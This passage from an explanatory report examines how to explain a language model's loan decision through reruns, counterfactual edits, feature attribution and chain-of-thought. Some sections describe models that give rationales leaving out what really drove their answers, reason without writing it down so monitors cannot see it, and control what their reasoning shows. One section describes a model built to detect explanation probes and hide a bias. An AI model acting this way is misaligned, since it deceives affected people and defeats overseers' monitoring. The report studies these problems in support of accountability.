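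A model's medical decisions can depend heavily on its configuration. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* compared 24 configurations of 17 models. None of its 1,386 comparisons between patients of different race or sex was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, about 70 would be expected to look significant by chance. But the same white male reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. The finding of no racial difference is also less certain for opioids than for pain ratings, because one of the paper's two studies could not rule out opioid differences of about 20 points.

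Variation between identical runs can by itself produce changes that look like discrimination. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, adding a name or demographic label to a CV pushed 24.5% to 50% of GPT-6 Luna's original top candidates out of the top five, but rerunning the model on unchanged CVs also changed about 30% of its shortlist. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the edits pushed out 3.7% to 14.8% of the original top candidates, less than the 18% of the shortlist that changed on reruns.

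A comparison with reruns must account for the number of scores compared. *AgentFairBench* compares scores across six groups of names. Even if the names have no effect, the gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is on average 2.25 times the gap between two. An earlier draft of the paper reported substantial disparity because the gap across the six groups was about 2.4 times the gap between two runs. After the correction, a small effect remained in four of the hiring tests, with white male names scoring lowest.

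All of these studies report averages over many files, which can hide large effects on a few applicants. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a large experiment with synthetic résumés, describes rare but consequential effects that smaller studies may not detect.

### Edits that change more than one thing

Names are easy to swap, but a name can suggest ancestry, class and culture together, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes. If changing a name changes the decision, the test doesn't show which of these was responsible. The pain study also cites *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), which found across 14.8 million prompts that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. Finding no effect from changing one name would therefore not rule out an effect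 of ethnicity.

Rewriting a passage to change one attribute can change others too. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to check whether proposed edits changed only the intended attribute, and this check removed 42% of the attributes they had planned to test. The model's ratings came within one point of human ratings 80% of the time, so some flawed edits probably got through.

Rewriting a text to change one attribute can also change other things, such as its grammar. *RATE* (2024), a method for testing models that score text, deals with this by rewriting twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing one with the original, because both contain the side effects of rewriting. A lender could do the same with a loan applicant's letter. A simpler check is to change an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, and see whether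 the refusal rate changes.

Changing one fact can also make a file unrealistic if that fact normally goes with others. Wachter and colleagues deliberately treat variables as independent, because building an accurate causal model of how they relate is hard. But if the lender raises a part-time cashier's income to 6,000 euros a month and leaves the job unchanged, the mismatch itself might affect the model's output. Changing the job too makes the file realistic, but then the test no longer isolates income.

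Which inputs the lender should change depends on the question. To find out whether the model used the income figure, the lender should change only that figure, to another believable value. To tell the applicant what would happen if they earned more, it should also change any other inputs that a better-paid job would affect. If the lender uses one test to answer the other question, its explanation could be wrong even if every rerun was accurate.

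Editing inputs cannot rule out a factor that nobody thought to test, such as an applicant's place in a list. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four candidates at once, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, which was comparable to or larger than any effect of names. If a lender's model ranks applicants together, testing one file alone would miss the effects of the list order and the other applicants.

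### Agents that use tools

Many systems now work as agents: the model can call other software, such as a credit-bureau search, and choose its next step based on the result. For these systems, editing the file is not enough. If the lender removes a missed payment from the file but the credit bureau still reports it, the agent can still find it. The edit could also lead the agent to run a search that it didn't run originally, leaving no recorded result to reuse. The lender must then query the live service, whose data may have changed, or invent a result.

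Researchers handle this by replaying the agent's run up to a chosen step. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a list of search results and lets the agent continue from there, so that everything before the deletion is identical. *ReplayRCA* (2026) repeats the agent's actions up to a chosen point, checks that each result matches the record exactly, and then replaces the next action. It compares these changed runs with runs in which the agent's own action is repeated, because the agent might finish differently even when nothing is changed. Replaying works in a test environment that always responds the same way, which a live credit bureau may not.

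Even a saved copy of the environment may be incomplete. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports a test on 24 saved states of an environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always matched each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers. Saving that position as well made every copy match the original run.

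This test used fixed rules instead of a language model, and the final outcomes were the same in every case, so it doesn't show how often replay errors would change a loan decision. It does show that a lender has to check its replays against the original run, not just against each other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who explains an agent's behaviour by its history to report how closely the replay matched the original run. Where a provider's model cannot be replayed exactly, they would compare the range of results over many runs.

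### What has to be kept, and who has it

A later test is possible only if somebody has kept what the original decision depended on. According to Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, companies often log what goes into and comes out of an AI service but omit the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents and the settings. Several companies may each hold part of the evidence, while the one that owes the explanation lacks some of it. For a lender that rents its model, the likely division is:

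| Needed for the test | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|
| the exact model version, in working order | provider |
| the full prompt, including the lender's instruction and the applicant's file | deployer |
| settings | deployer for those it chose, provider for the rest |
| retrieved documents, in their order | deployer or its search supplier |
| tool outputs | deployer if it saved them, otherwise the tool's supplier |

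The lender can save most of this when the model makes the decision. The model version is harder to save because software often requests a model by a general name that points to the newest version. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used such a name and did not log the version in its main runs. The researchers could infer it only because a separate test on the same day had recorded it.

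A version name may not be enough either. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that a service can appear to work normally while changes to its weights, software or hardware alter the model's behaviour. They also found that the same model could be noticeably more stable with one hosting company than with another.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) examined how common such changes might be by sending hourly requests to 189 hosted models for more than four months and checking for shifts in the probabilities of a single token. It identified 37 suspected changes at seven providers, two of which said they could not share details. All but three of the suspected changes affected models with publicly available weights, so choosing an open model protects a lender only if the lender runs its own copy.

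A lender can detect some changes by rerunning the original file. If the model refused it in 92 of 100 runs at the time of the decision but in only 60 of 100 a month later, something has changed, and new tests would not explain the old decision. A rate still near 92% is some evidence that the model treats this file as before, but edited versions of the file could still give different results than they would have at the time of the decision.

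Once a provider retires the model, even the procedure for handling trade secrets would help only if the provider had kept a working copy. The lender should therefore test the main factors and forbidden factors before sending the refusal, and save every edited file and output. It could also require the provider by contract to keep the version available for as long as applicants can contest decisions. Saved results would not cover a factor that an applicant raises only later. The lender could test that factor on the replacement model, but the result would show how a new application might fare, not why the old model refused the first one.

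## Feature attribution

Rerunning the model on changed files produces a list of comparisons, which gets long when there are many factors. Feature attribution condenses such comparisons into one number for each part of the input, its share in the output. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. Most of the methods predate today's language models, and researchers developed them mainly for photographs, short texts and tables with fixed columns.

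### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model near one input by a simple weighted sum. For text, the procedure that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe has five steps:

1. Treat the text as a set of words, each either present or absent.
2. Delete random selections of words to make many altered texts.
3. Run the model on each one and record its score, such as the probability of refusal.
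4. Give more weight to the altered texts that are closest to the original.
5. Find the weighted sum of a few words that best reproduces the scores. Each word's coefficient is its attribution.

Feature attribution can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. In one post, the words it relied on included "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

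A weighted sum adds each word's effect separately, so it cannot represent effects that depend on a combination of words. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits and reporting the result to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found further sources of uncertainty in the way LIME fits the sum.

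### Shapley values

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint payoff among players. It starts from a baseline file, puts in the applicant's facts one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. The result depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all facts, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out fact i. f(S) is the model's output when the file has the applicant's values for the facts in S and baseline values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orderings of the facts in which exactly those in S come before i.

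*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares assigned to the input facts, only Shapley values have three properties. The shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. A fact that is missing from the input gets a share of zero. If the model changes so that a fact contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other facts, that fact's share doesn't fall.

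For a points table, SHAP can reproduce an established US lending practice. When the model is a weighted sum, a factor's Shapley value is its weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average in a baseline group. If that group is applicants who only just passed, the Shapley values are the shortfalls that lenders may use to pick their principal reasons. These values are informative because each factor in a points table has the same effect whatever the others are, which is not guaranteed in a language model.

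### Equal shares for different refusals

For the refused loan, the natural baseline is a file with a higher income and a clean payment record, which the model approves. If the output is 1 for refusal and 0 for approval, the calculation takes two orders:

| Order | A: income | A: missed payment | B: income | B: missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| missed payment first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
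| average (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In version A, where either fact is enough for refusal, the fact added first always causes the refusal, while in version B, which requires both, the fact added second does. Averaging over the orders removes this difference, so income and the missed payment get one half each in both versions, even though correcting only one of them changes nothing in A and reverses the decision in B. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) contains the same result for two decision rules with three features.

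The problem remains when the model's answers vary. In the previous section's invented example, the refusal rate was 92% originally, 90% after changing only the income, 89% after removing only the missed payment, and 6% after both changes. The Shapley values are 42.5 points for income and 43.5 for the missed payment. An applicant might conclude that a clean record alone would roughly halve the refusal rate, but it would lower the rate by only 3 points. The lender needed all four refusal rates to calculate the Shapley values, so it already had the accurate answer.

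LIME can do somewhat better here because it gives more weight to files closer to the original. If a file with one changed fact counts half as much as the original and a file with two counts a quarter, the coefficients are 1/3 each in version A and 2/3 each in version B, whereas with equal weights they are 1/2 in both versions. Even so, an applicant who saw "1/3 and 1/3" could hardly work out that both facts had to change.

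A third number, the interaction between the two facts, would distinguish the versions. It is the output with both facts, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. This gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in version A and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in version B. But with many facts, there would be too many interactions to list in a readable letter.

Both facts meet the condition of causal truth in both versions, since each affects the outcome either alone or once the other has changed. Shares can mislead in other cases, as two further examples by Fernández-Loría and colleagues show. In one, a feature got the largest share of a score, 10 points out of 22, yet changing it could never alter the decision, because it only raised scores that were already above the threshold. Calculating the shares for the decision instead of the score solves that problem. But in the other example, a feature got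 a share of zero in the decision because its effects in different orders cancelled out, even though changing that feature alone would have reversed the decision.

Coverage, the condition that some change to the cited factors would reverse the decision, is harder to meet. A letter that cites both facts meets it in both versions, but the lender can't tell from the shares whether it needs to cite both. Fernández-Loría and colleagues showed this with a simulated lender built on data from 71,938 real loans. For one refused applicant, who had asked for $28,000, SHAP ranked the loan amount first. Rerunning the model showed that it would have approved the applicant with an average loan amount, or with the same loan amount and an average income and credit history. The SHAP ranking revealed neither fact. They add that they are not criticizing SHAP itself, because its designers did not intend it to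 explain decisions.

### Integrated gradients and attention

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly. A language model turns every token into numbers, so software can calculate gradients for all the tokens at once. But a gradient can be zero for a factor that matters if the output has levelled off. In version A, a slightly higher income has no effect because the missed payment is still enough for a refusal.

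To avoid this, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and F is the output, such as the probability of the token "refused". For text, the baseline can be the input with each token's numbers replaced by zeros. In practice, the software calculates the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), as with SHAP.

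The two methods can still give different results for the same function. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is 0 and 0, and the input is 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. SHAP attributes half to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". Each method is the only one to satisfy some list of reasonable-sounding requirements, so proofs of uniqueness cannot settle which attribution a refused applicant should receive. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients was unique, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) supplied four new lists of requirements for it in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

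Some researchers instead use attention weights, which control how much each position in the text draws on every other position when a layer mixes information. The model computes these weights whenever it runs, so obtaining them takes almost no extra computation. But a large weight shows only that one layer drew heavily on a position, and later layers may not have used that information. After the first few layers, the numbers at "payment" also contain information from elsewhere in the file.

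Gradients and attention weights require access to the model's internals, so a lender that rents its model usually can't calculate them. It can use LIME and SHAP, which need only the model's outputs.

### Files with thousands of tokens

Each additional feature doubles the number of versions of a file that an exact Shapley calculation must test. A file of 2,000 tokens would need 2²⁰⁰⁰ versions, a number with 603 digits. SHAP therefore uses only a sample of the possible orders in which tokens can be added. Adding 2,000 tokens one at a time in a single order still takes about 2,000 runs of the model, so 100 orders take about 200,000. A faster version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum as LIME does, with the weights set so that the result approximates the Shapley values. Sovrano and colleagues note that such approximations can be less faithful than exact values.

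Single tokens are also poor units for an explanation. Deleting "no" from "no missed payments" reverses the meaning, so the token could get a large share that has little bearing on the applicant. The lender can instead treat each sentence or document as one feature, delete random selections of them, and apply LIME or SHAP to the results. With ten passages, exact Shapley values require only 1,024 versions of the file. But each share then covers a whole passage, so a large share for the paragraph on payment history doesn't show whether the missed payment or something else in it mattered.

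Whatever the units, the lender has to choose a baseline, and this choice can determine the attributions. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who has the same income and a clean record. In version B, the missed payment gets the whole share and income gets zero. In version A, the model also refuses the baseline applicant, so both facts get zero. SHAP normally uses the average output over a sample of other inputs as its baseline. This explains why the model was more likely to refuse this applicant than an average one, not why it refused the loan rather than approving it.

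SHAP software also usually fills in missing facts as if they were independent of one another, which can produce unrealistic files. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, as income and savings often are, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Roughly, equally good models can rely on different features in a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model cannot stay the same for all of them. This is less of a problem for a legal explanation, because the applicant needs to know about the one model that refused the loan. But it means a provider's update could change the ranking without changing many decisions.

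### Early tests of attribution methods

Many early attribution methods produced saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed two tests of these methods. The first replaces a trained model's weights with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the model learned. The second retrains the model on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, did not depend on the model's weights or training data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depended on the pictures used, and that guided backpropagation passed a modified test. Failing a check is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared.

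Different methods often give different explanations of the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of their top 11 words. Matching exact ranks is a strict measure, and the model was of an older type. But the methods also disagreed more on credit applicants with 20 features than on criminal defendants with seven, which suggests that disagreement would be a problem for long loan files.

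Methods with different baselines measure different things, so their disagreement doesn't prove that every method is wrong. But it lets a lender pick the most convenient explanation. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on, 86% of responses gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or no answer. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often, but methods can agree and still be wrong.

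Companies could also design models to mislead these methods. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial files, many of which look unlike real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can exploit this to hide a bias. For example, a lender's system could detect the artificial files and assess them by income alone, while assessing real applicants by ethnicity. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. Realistic edits, such as changing only a name, are harder to detect than files with random gaps.

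### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what someone can infer about a model from an attribution alone, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's chance of approval. The theorem covers methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

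The theorem makes two further assumptions. The feature must take a range of values, with at least part of the baseline lying outside the range the applicant is asking about. And the possible models must include functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. Under these assumptions, any rule for answering the applicant's question from the attribution satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

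Both terms are worst-case success rates, one for each possible answer. A rule that correctly classifies every model of one kind at least 80% of the time must therefore be right at most about 20% of the time for some models of the other kind, and guessing with a weighted coin would achieve the same two rates.

The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it further away. Income's share also depends on the model's behaviour near the baseline, so changing that behaviour can give income any share. Income can therefore have a positive share whether more income would help the applicant, hurt them or make no difference.

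The theorem concerns the worst case among all possible models, so it doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about any particular lender's model, and a user who knows more about the model may do better. It also doesn't apply to LIME or plain gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on networks trained on eight standard datasets, five of tables (one on credit approval), three of images and none of text. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, though not on images.

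Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question about the model and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In their ten-feature example, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which a small change to a feature matters, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes that the model's output changes only gradually as its input changes, and that the same input always produces the same output.

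### Rationales for human-rights judgments

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) ran the clearest recent test on legal text in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a language model far smaller than any frontier model, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The data contained 1,573 cases with a violation and the same number without. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.77.

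They then extracted rationales, which are the pieces of text that supposedly led to the prediction. One technique, MaRC, learns which tokens it can blank out while the model still makes the same prediction. Another, ISR, tries several attribution methods on each case and keeps the selection of text whose masking changes the prediction most. Namazov and colleagues scored the rationales in two ways. Sufficiency measures how much of the model's confidence remains when it sees only the rationale, and comprehensiveness measures how much confidence it loses when the rationale is removed. Higher is better for both:

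| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| random selection | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| attention | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 |

By these measures, LIME, integrated gradients and attention were hardly better than picking text at random. MaRC did well on both, but it searches for text that is sufficient and comprehensive, so its high scores partly reflect what it was built to do. The same applies to ISR's comprehensiveness score. Whether attention counts as a faithful explanation depended on the test, however. When the model saw only the selected text, attention's selections brought it closest to its full accuracy, with an F1 score of 0.73. Attention also did best when Namazov and colleagues removed the selected tokens and retrained the model.

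The legal evaluation covered ten cases in which the Court had found a violation. One expert read the facts and marked the passages that supported this outcome. A second expert saw only the extracted text and judged whether it supported a violation and whether it was enough to infer one. ISR's rationales failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments, such as "stated that, based", or stray dates and section numbers. The first expert marked whole paragraphs or long passages but selected less text overall than MaRC (3,959 tokens against 5,183).

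The model may have relied on stray dates and punctuation, in which case the rationales faithfully described a bad model. Or masking most of a judgment may have produced text so strange that the model's reaction reveals little about how it reads a normal case. The scores can't distinguish these possibilities, because they also come from masked text. The failure rates are rough, since they rest on ten cases and one expert's judgment. But under either explanation, a person who received such fragments could not use them to contest a decision.

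### The AI Act ranking

Sovrano and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion about SHAP. They scored ten explanation methods against the requirements they found in the AI Act. For Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation, SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1, followed by Anchors with 0.68. To calculate the scores, they used the research literature to rate each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability, then weighted the properties by how strongly the law seems to require them. ChatGPT drafted the ratings and the researchers revised all of them. SHAP's score benefits from their reading that Article 86 does not require an explanation to cover the model's full rationale.

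This ranking is compatible with the Court of Human Rights study, in which attribution on long judgments produced fragments that no lawyer would accept. The ranking is relative, so the best of the ten methods may still not be good enough. Namazov and colleagues also did not test SHAP, and their expert judged whether text fragments justified a legal conclusion, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. SHAP's highest scores for faithfulness are for exact values, which a lender can calculate for a table with a dozen columns but not for a long text. A bank whose credit model has 12 numerical inputs could therefore reasonably use SHAP to identify the "main elements" of a decision. The Dutch data-protection authority's draft similarly discusses SHAP only for models of medium complexity.

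The ratings are open to dispute. SHAP gets 5 out of 5 for leaving out only irrelevant features, although a feature's exact Shapley value can be zero even when changing that feature would reverse the decision. DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals, scores about 0.67 under the same formula, largely because its results change between runs. That seems partly unfair, because "a clean payment record" and "a higher income" are both correct counterfactuals in version B, so a method that gives either one is right each time.

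### Attribution against the six conditions

| Condition | Result for a language model's decision |
|---|---|
| Contrast | met only if the lender states the baseline and the model approves it |
| Causal truth | unreliable: a factor can get a large share of the score without affecting the decision |
| Coverage | not met by the shares alone, which are the same in versions A and B |
| No material omission | unreliable: effects can cancel out, and a company can hide a factor |
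| Intelligibility | possible for a few passages or facts, poor for single tokens |
| Checkability | possible for LIME and SHAP if the lender discloses the model version, settings, baseline and sampling; the other methods also need the model's internals |

The lender should therefore not give the applicant an attribution as the explanation, except perhaps when the model is close to a points table. An attribution could still help the lender decide what to test. Integrated gradients covers every token of the file in a few hundred runs at most, so it might reveal a factor that nobody had thought of. If a provider ran it and found that a large share of the attribution fell on the applicant's first name, the lender could change the name, rerun the model, and measure whether the refusal rate changed.

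## Chain-of-thought as an explanation

A lender has to run extra calculations to get an attribution, and the result is a list of numbers. The model has already written the chain-of-thought, which often reads like a loan officer's notes. The chain-of-thought can also affect the decision, because it is part of the model's input when the model writes "refused". On a problem with many steps, the text can hold intermediate results that the model could not have worked out in a single pass through its layers.

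But the reasoning can omit details of the file that changed the decision, and it can include steps without which the model would still have refused. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three forms of unfaithful reasoning, and no single test detects all of them. A model may in effect have settled on its answer before it writes a justification. It may benefit from the extra computation of generating more tokens, although the words don't reflect that computation. Or the exact wording may carry information that no ordinary reader would notice.

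### Measurements on frontier models

The most detailed recent results concern GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI measures "monitorability", roughly how well a second model, the monitor, can work out what the first one did. Guan, Wang and colleagues designed the tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In the tests closest to a legal explanation, researchers change the input, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor judges from the reasoning whether the change influenced the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps of a solution or predict a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its task.

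A monitor could catch every influence by always answering yes, so the score multiplies two rates:

score = (share of influenced answers it flags) × (share of other answers it clears)

A monitor that flags 80% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags every answer scores 0, and one that flags half of them at random scores 0.25.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Most of the decrease came from shorter reasoning, some of it empty or nearly empty, and the gap with earlier models narrowed when the reasoning was longer. The gap remained in a test called Health Queries: Patient Opinion, which, judging by its name, adds a patient's own view to a medical question. The addition shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave an "independent-looking rationale" for them. Similarly,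 if an employee had added a note to a loan file saying that the applicant seemed unreliable, a model might follow the note but mention only income in its reasoning.

In the same health test, Astra's final answers cited the added material more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the reasoning is not always the more revealing text. But across all the tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, which means the reasoning does contain information about what the model did.

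Astra can also do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this can presumably also weigh an income against a missed payment without writing out its reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

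A third change is that Astra can control what its reasoning contains. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords or use only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. One instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra's reasoning described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, and Astra then answered correctly.

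This matters for a duty to explain because the deployer writes the instruction. A lender could tell the model never to mention postcodes, and the reasoning would then show no sign of them, whatever effect they had on the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues used a similar instruction to create the hidden preferences in their tests of Gemma 3 27B. However, models in AISI's tests had difficulty keeping specified content out of reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words. The tests also don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

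OpenAI has since released a successor and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* in November 2026. Results from other developers are less uniform. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon as legible and informative but harder to monitor than that of past models. Anthropic's automated audits consistently found some unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. The companies use different tests, so nobody can rank their models by these results. None of the companies publishes a set of tests that covers all three forms of unfaithfulness.

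Some measures of monitorability would also be poor guides to whether a chain of thought could serve as a legal explanation. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a language model rate whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several frontier models scored highly. But reasoning that cites a low income and a missed payment gives a person enough to refuse a loan, so it would get the same rating even if the model had refused because of the applicant's religion. Emmons and colleagues present the ratings as a complement to tests on evasive models, not a replacement for them.

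### Planting a hint

Since at least 2023, when Turpin and colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers have been adding hints to questions and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions them. In one test, Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always option A. Biasing features like this one lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on a suite of 13 tasks, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer and found that only one mentioned the bias.

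Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had such training. They ran each question with and without a hint, kept the cases in which the hint switched the answer to the hinted option, and counted how often the reasoning mentioned the hint. They also corrected for switches that random variation would have caused. The six kinds of hint included a user's suggestion, a visual pattern, an answer hidden in the file's metadata, and a message presenting the answer as obtained through unauthorised access to a system.

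Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. But Claude mentioned the unauthorised access more often than R1 did, in 41% of cases compared with 19%. A model's average rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it will mention a particular kind of influence.

Open models vary just as widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) evaluated a broad range of them and found rates between 39.7% and 89.9% across 12 models, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). Training method predicted a model's rate better than size did.

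Longer reasoning isn't necessarily more faithful. *Lie to Me* notes that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer in Chen and colleagues' tests, but OpenAI found that monitorability generally rose with length. The two results may be compatible. A model that generally writes more has more chances to mention an influence, but when a particular answer needs a long justification, the evidence may not have supported it.

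One objection is that a model can leave out a hint without misreporting its reasoning. It might narrow four options to two by calculation, then use the hint to choose between them. Its account of the calculation would then be accurate but incomplete. People also regularly leave out influences on their decisions, often without knowing it.

That is a fair reason not to call such texts lies, but it does not help a lender much. These tests count only the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Without the hint, the model answered the same question differently, so the reasons in the text were not enough by themselves. A US credit notice that left out such a decisive factor would probably omit a principal reason.

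The more serious limitation is that a hint test checks only whether the model mentions the hint. A model could mention every planted hint and still leave out an applicant's religion. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, religion was one of the facts in the file rather than a planted hint, and the reasoning rarely cited it when the decision flipped.

### Cutting and altering the reasoning

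Another kind of test measures whether the text affects the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues altered a model's written reasoning in four ways. They cut it off early and made the model answer, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, replaced the text with a row of dots, and paraphrased it.

The effect of written reasoning depended heavily on the task. It changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three of eight sets of questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so there was no sign of a code hidden in the wording. The models were from 2023, and the larger ones often relied on their reasoning less.

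A step's position can also affect how much it influences the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes work in which researchers corrupted individual steps and measured the effect on the answer's score. The effect disappeared about 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning. If that holds for loan decisions, the closing sentences, which often summarize the reasons most neatly, would be the least likely to have influenced the decision.

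Deleting a step to see whether the answer changes applies the but-for test to sentences, and it has the same weakness. In version A of the loan case, where either fact is enough for refusal, the lender could delete the sentence about income or the one about the missed payment without changing the result. It would be wrong to conclude that neither had any effect. The answer may also stay the same because the model can recover the deleted fact from the file.

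A more informative test treats the file and the reasoning as two separate inputs. Suppose the lender saves the reasoning that the model writes for the original file, and the reasoning it writes for a copy with a clean payment record. It then combines each file with each text and counts refusals. For a model that behaves roughly as in version B, where refusal requires both facts, the invented results might be:

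| | Reasoning written for the original file | Reasoning written for the clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | 92% refused | 30% refused |
| File with a clean record | 75% refused | 8% refused |

Replacing only the reasoning lowers the refusal rate by 62 percentage points, and replacing only the file lowers it by 17. Most of the missed payment's effect therefore passes through the reasoning, but some does not. These figures are approximate at best, because in two of the four combinations the reasoning contradicts the file, and the model may react to the contradiction.

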